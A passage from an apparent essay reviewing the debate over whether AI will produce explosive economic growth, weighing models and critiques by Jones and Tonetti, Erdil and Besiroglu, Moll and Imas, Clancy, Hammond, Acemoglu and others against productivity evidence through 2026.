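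Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing 0.3. First, they cite a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues of many estimates, which puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about that level, though other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Second, they point out that σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because a company facing higher wages can both hand whole tasks to machines and adjust how much of each task it does. This is a good criticism of Erdil and Besiroglu's higher range, but it doesn't establish how much lower σ is. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other calibrated models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

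Economists have also built models in which growth explodes even though bottlenecks persist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that even an economy on its way to full automation automates its last tasks slowly. Growth still explodes in their model once capital can accumulate, although wages stagnate in the long run.

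### Looking for early signs

We might at least see explosive growth coming in the statistics. In a 2015 study, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which growth accelerates without limit. If it were, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a rising share of income. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

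Newer figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. That is consistent with machines replacing labor, but productivity growth is only at its postwar average, and the share of income going to computers has fallen. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons, such as companies facing less competition.

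Tests like these can show that growth is not accelerating now, but they are much worse at ruling out a later acceleration. In the simulations at the historical pace, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for 0.5% growth look identical for 75 years, so no test run during that time could distinguish them.

### Is AI just faster automation?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but object to using past automation to predict how long those links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but most of his points also apply to the March version. He notes that the model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

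In the model, a new idea helps with every task according to a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at bottlenecks because that is most profitable. This is plausible, but the incentive isn't new. Construction, teaching and nursing have long been expensive, and the potential profit has not been enough to get them automated. He also points out that the model has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves. And if AI makes nurses and electricians better at their jobs without replacing them, the assumption that people improve by only 0.5% a year could be much too low.

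Coey's most important suggestion is to add digital workers, a third way of doing each task, whose numbers grow with investment. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's accumulable labor in different notation. Adding it to the equations doesn't settle much, because machines in the model can already multiply through investment and replace people perfectly within a task. People still do some tasks because the machines are bad at them. Digital workers would make a difference only if they were good at those tasks.

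Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak about a later revision of the paper, expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, by contrast, automating half of the remaining human tasks would take about 40 years. The blogger thinks these different timelines, especially for the arrival of general-purpose robots, explain nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

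That diagnosis seems right, but the case for 2030 is weak. It relies on the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete is increasing rapidly, and on the blogger's claim that the same pattern extends to physical work. By contrast, most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, so they could hardly show a break that began with recent AI systems.

The blogger also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. This is too strong, because a shortage of electricity can hold down output just as a shortage of workers can. But if robots can build power plants, investment can end the electricity shortage without the need to wait for more people.

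## The second counter-reply: AI will take decades to change the economy

Even an AI that could do nearly every job would change little until companies put it to use, which took decades with earlier technologies. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this kind of delay to explain the productivity paradox. American power companies opened their first stations in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

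In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity did not start growing quickly until the 1920s.

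David thought computers might be at the stage electric motors had reached in 1900. The revival in productivity growth that began five years after he wrote fits his account, though it faded sooner than he might have hoped.

### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, applied the same idea to AI. They saw no contradiction between excitement about AI and weak productivity figures, because investors were betting on future gains that statistics about the past could not show. They considered whether the hopes were false, the statistics wrong, or the gains limited to a few firms, but thought delays explained more.

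Delays can also distort the statistics. Suppose a company's 100 employees make $10 million worth of goods a year, and the company takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops 10%. The ten employees are producing a better way of working, but statisticians mostly don't count that as investment. When the ten return to production, output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point, although the real improvement is 15%. Economists call this dip and later climb the productivity J-curve.

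In a 2021 paper on the J-curve, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP in 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if such hidden investments related to computer hardware and software were counted. This correction is large, but even if it had all built up within twenty years, it would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

The J-curve means that weak productivity figures now don't rule out a later boom, but they don't make one likely, since a technology that will never pay off produces the same figures. Slow adoption is also a problem for anyone predicting explosive growth, because even a 16-fold rise in output over 40 years is only about 7% growth a year.

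### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much more of the case for AI than most skeptics do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, and they point out that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. An undergraduate textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce an explosion once capital replaces labor. But they think five assumptions all have to hold:

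1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself advances explosively.

The second assumption applies the weak-links idea to consumer spending. If legal advice becomes nearly free, people might spend the savings at restaurants with human waiters.

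Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich society will be before thinking about growth rates. Over 15 years, output doubles if it grows 4.7% a year, rises tenfold at 16.6%, and rises about 51-fold at 30%. They consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which they think would already be massive, and they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely".

Their list makes explosive growth look less likely than it is. If each assumption had an independent 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But AI that quickly automated the whole economy would likely automate research too, so the assumptions probably aren't independent. The fifth isn't strictly necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu can get 30% growth from sufficiently cheap AI workers without any technological progress. Cyberattacks would have to destroy an enormous amount every year to cut growth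 from 30% to 5%. The case depends mostly on the first two assumptions.

Moll has also bet money on his view. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with an earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Ho staked $200,000 against $50,000 from two others. At those odds, Moll would expect to profit if he put the chance of such growth anywhere below 20%, so the bet alone doesn't show that he considers it "extremely unlikely".

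Even if Moll wins, that won't settle much about explosive growth. He and Imas decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080, while Erdil and Besiroglu's odds cover the whole century, so both pairs could be right.

### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the speed of automation in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They asked whether, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would reach ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

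In Clancy's simple model, invention requires many essential tasks, and each needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free can supply the extra hours on the remaining tasks, and growth stays at 2% a year. Growth becomes explosive only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent explosive growth. A robot may have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Audiences want human musicians, and many professions require a license. He doesn't think any one of these would be enough, but he thinks all of them together probably would be.

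Besiroglu replied that a richer world could spend money to avoid many delays. A company could launch a hundred different rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. He also thinks that AI as capable as a person would require fewer changes to existing businesses than past machines did. This is the best answer to the electric motor analogy. Owners had to rebuild factories around motors, but a company could give an AI system a departing employee's email account and job description. This argument is stronger for office jobs than for plumbing, and it holds only if the AI can do the whole job.

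Clancy called many of these replies speculative, which is fair, but nobody has measured how much delay his bottlenecks would cause either. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he concluded that both sides' arguments are weak. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, for the probability that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median expert gave 25% and the median superforecaster gave 5%. After they had read one another's arguments, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' was 2.5%.

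### Why growth might speed up only briefly

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, answered the review in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He thinks growth models exaggerate what an economy gains from adding more of the same inputs. A pizzeria that sells more pizza can spend more on improving its pizza, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help much with those.

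For the same reason, he expects the returns to research to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply. If he is right, β would eventually have to exceed 1, rather than 0.68, for growth to accelerate in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The worry is reasonable because their estimate of the returns comes from an economy where research effort grew a few percent a year. However, he doesn't estimate how quickly the returns would fall.

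Hammond also cites Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP tends to grow by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Philippon found only one break in 130 years of American data, around 1930, after the spread of electricity, and none caused by computers. If AI causes another break, growth will speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then its percentage rate will drift down again. Hammond struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year "on a sustained basis", but a short burst at that rate would still be explosive growth by the review's definition.

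His argument about consumers is less convincing. He thinks that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. That could happen eventually, but GDP counts a new power plant as output when a company builds it, so investment could keep growth high as long as investors expected a return.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that AI will match even the productivity growth of 1995 to 2005. A spreadsheet can carry a wrong number through a budget, but it does the arithmetic correctly. AI systems can make plausible errors of their own, so an expert has to check their work, which uses up part of the time saved. Frey calls this the verification tax. In one study of customer support, where answers are fairly easy to check, an AI assistant raised productivity by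 about 14%. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI tools made them about 19% slower.

The programmers used tools from early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about current systems. Checking will still matter in law and medicine, where mistakes are serious. But Frey's argument applies to AI that people supervise, and the burden of checking falls as systems become more reliable or as one system learns to check another.

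### What the low forecasts leave out

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks automated × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of work is exposed to AI and expected firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of that within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on those tasks, total factor productivity rises by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives his estimate for GDP as less than 2% over the same period.

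The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put numbers from other studies into Acemoglu's framework. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's. When they instead assumed that AI would repeat the productivity waves of electricity and computing, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. So the computer precedent can support a forecast well above Acemoglu's.

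None of these figures is close to explosive growth, but Acemoglu's formula could hardly produce it. If AI took over every task at the same 14.4% saving, the formula would give a one-time gain of about 14%. It suits small changes to an otherwise unchanged economy. Potlogea and Ho describe a model that Epoch AI built to connect AI progress with economic growth, in which growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The review's formula makes this less surprising. With σ = 0.5, automating 30% of tasks roughly doubles output, which is enough for about four years of 20% growth if the automation happens that fast.

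Most economists do not expect AI to cause explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even when they assumed extremely rapid AI progress by 2030.

### The evidence so far

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects of AI on American productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects later.

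*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. About 70% of firms in the four countries surveyed use AI, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, but the executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. Nicholas Bloom, one of the survey's economists, is quite relaxed about such delays, observing that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet barely affected the wider economy in their first five years (Gao 2026, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*).

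Quarterly figures are too noisy to show much about AI's effect on productivity. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The rate was 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which covers the latest release. That is weak evidence of an AI boom, because growth over the whole year was 2.1%, the postwar average.

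Change has been much faster within the AI industry. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They think AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 2,000% a year. The growth estimate depends on whether better scores on AI tests translate into economic value, which they admit is uncertain. But $219 billion is less than 1% of American GDP, so the industry's growth could easily fail to show up in national productivity figures, as happened with computers before the 1990s.

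Carollo and colleagues think AI tools also appear to be speeding up research already, and one of their examples is AI coding tools used in AI research. AI companies can adopt AI more easily than almost any other company, since their staff know the technology and do most of their work on computers. But if their research speeds up, the systems that other companies adopt will also improve faster.

All this evidence concerns AI that does part of people's work, while Erdil and Besiroglu's claim is about AI that does most or all of it. Their formula gives only modest gains from automating the first few percent of tasks, so weak figures in 2026 fit both their view and Moll and Imas's.

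### Slow automation can still end in explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu find that, under realistic assumptions, delays in investment don't prevent explosive growth in their models. Slow automation is a harder problem. They reply that when σ is below 1, automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. Besiroglu told Clancy that if people are hard to replace, explosive growth would therefore probably come later but more suddenly.

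The review's formula shows how this could work. Let σ be 0.5 and suppose AI takes over 2% of all tasks each year, so that full automation takes fifty years. Compare this with an economy where AI takes over 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year:

| Tasks still left to people | Years to get there, at 2% of all tasks a year | Growth in the following year | Years to get there, at 2% of remaining tasks a year | Growth in the following year |
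|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| 50% | 25 | 9% | 34 | 4% |
| 20% | 40 | 23% | 80 | 4% |
| 10% | 45 | 56% | 114 | 4% |

If AI automates 2% of all tasks a year, annual growth passes 30% in the 43rd year, when people still do 16% of tasks. With σ = 0.3, it takes about three years longer. But growth is only 4% to 6% for the first fifteen years, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Their forecast could therefore be right, and explosive growth could still arrive in the late 2060s.

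These growth rates depend on the formula's generous assumptions, and shortages of land or energy could slow growth well before automation is complete. But the comparison shows that slow automation rules out explosive growth only if it also keeps slowing down as fewer tasks remain.

History supports Clancy here. Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates imply that machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the pattern shown in the last two columns. The easiest tasks are also usually automated first. Besiroglu expects AI to break the pattern because investors will target whatever holds back growth, and because more computing power can improve a system at many tasks at once. Clancy answered that the incentive isn't new, and growth didn't speed up. But investors have never been able to buy a machine that could learn almost any job. If they could, machines might quickly take over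 the remaining tasks, including those no one has managed to automate in two centuries.
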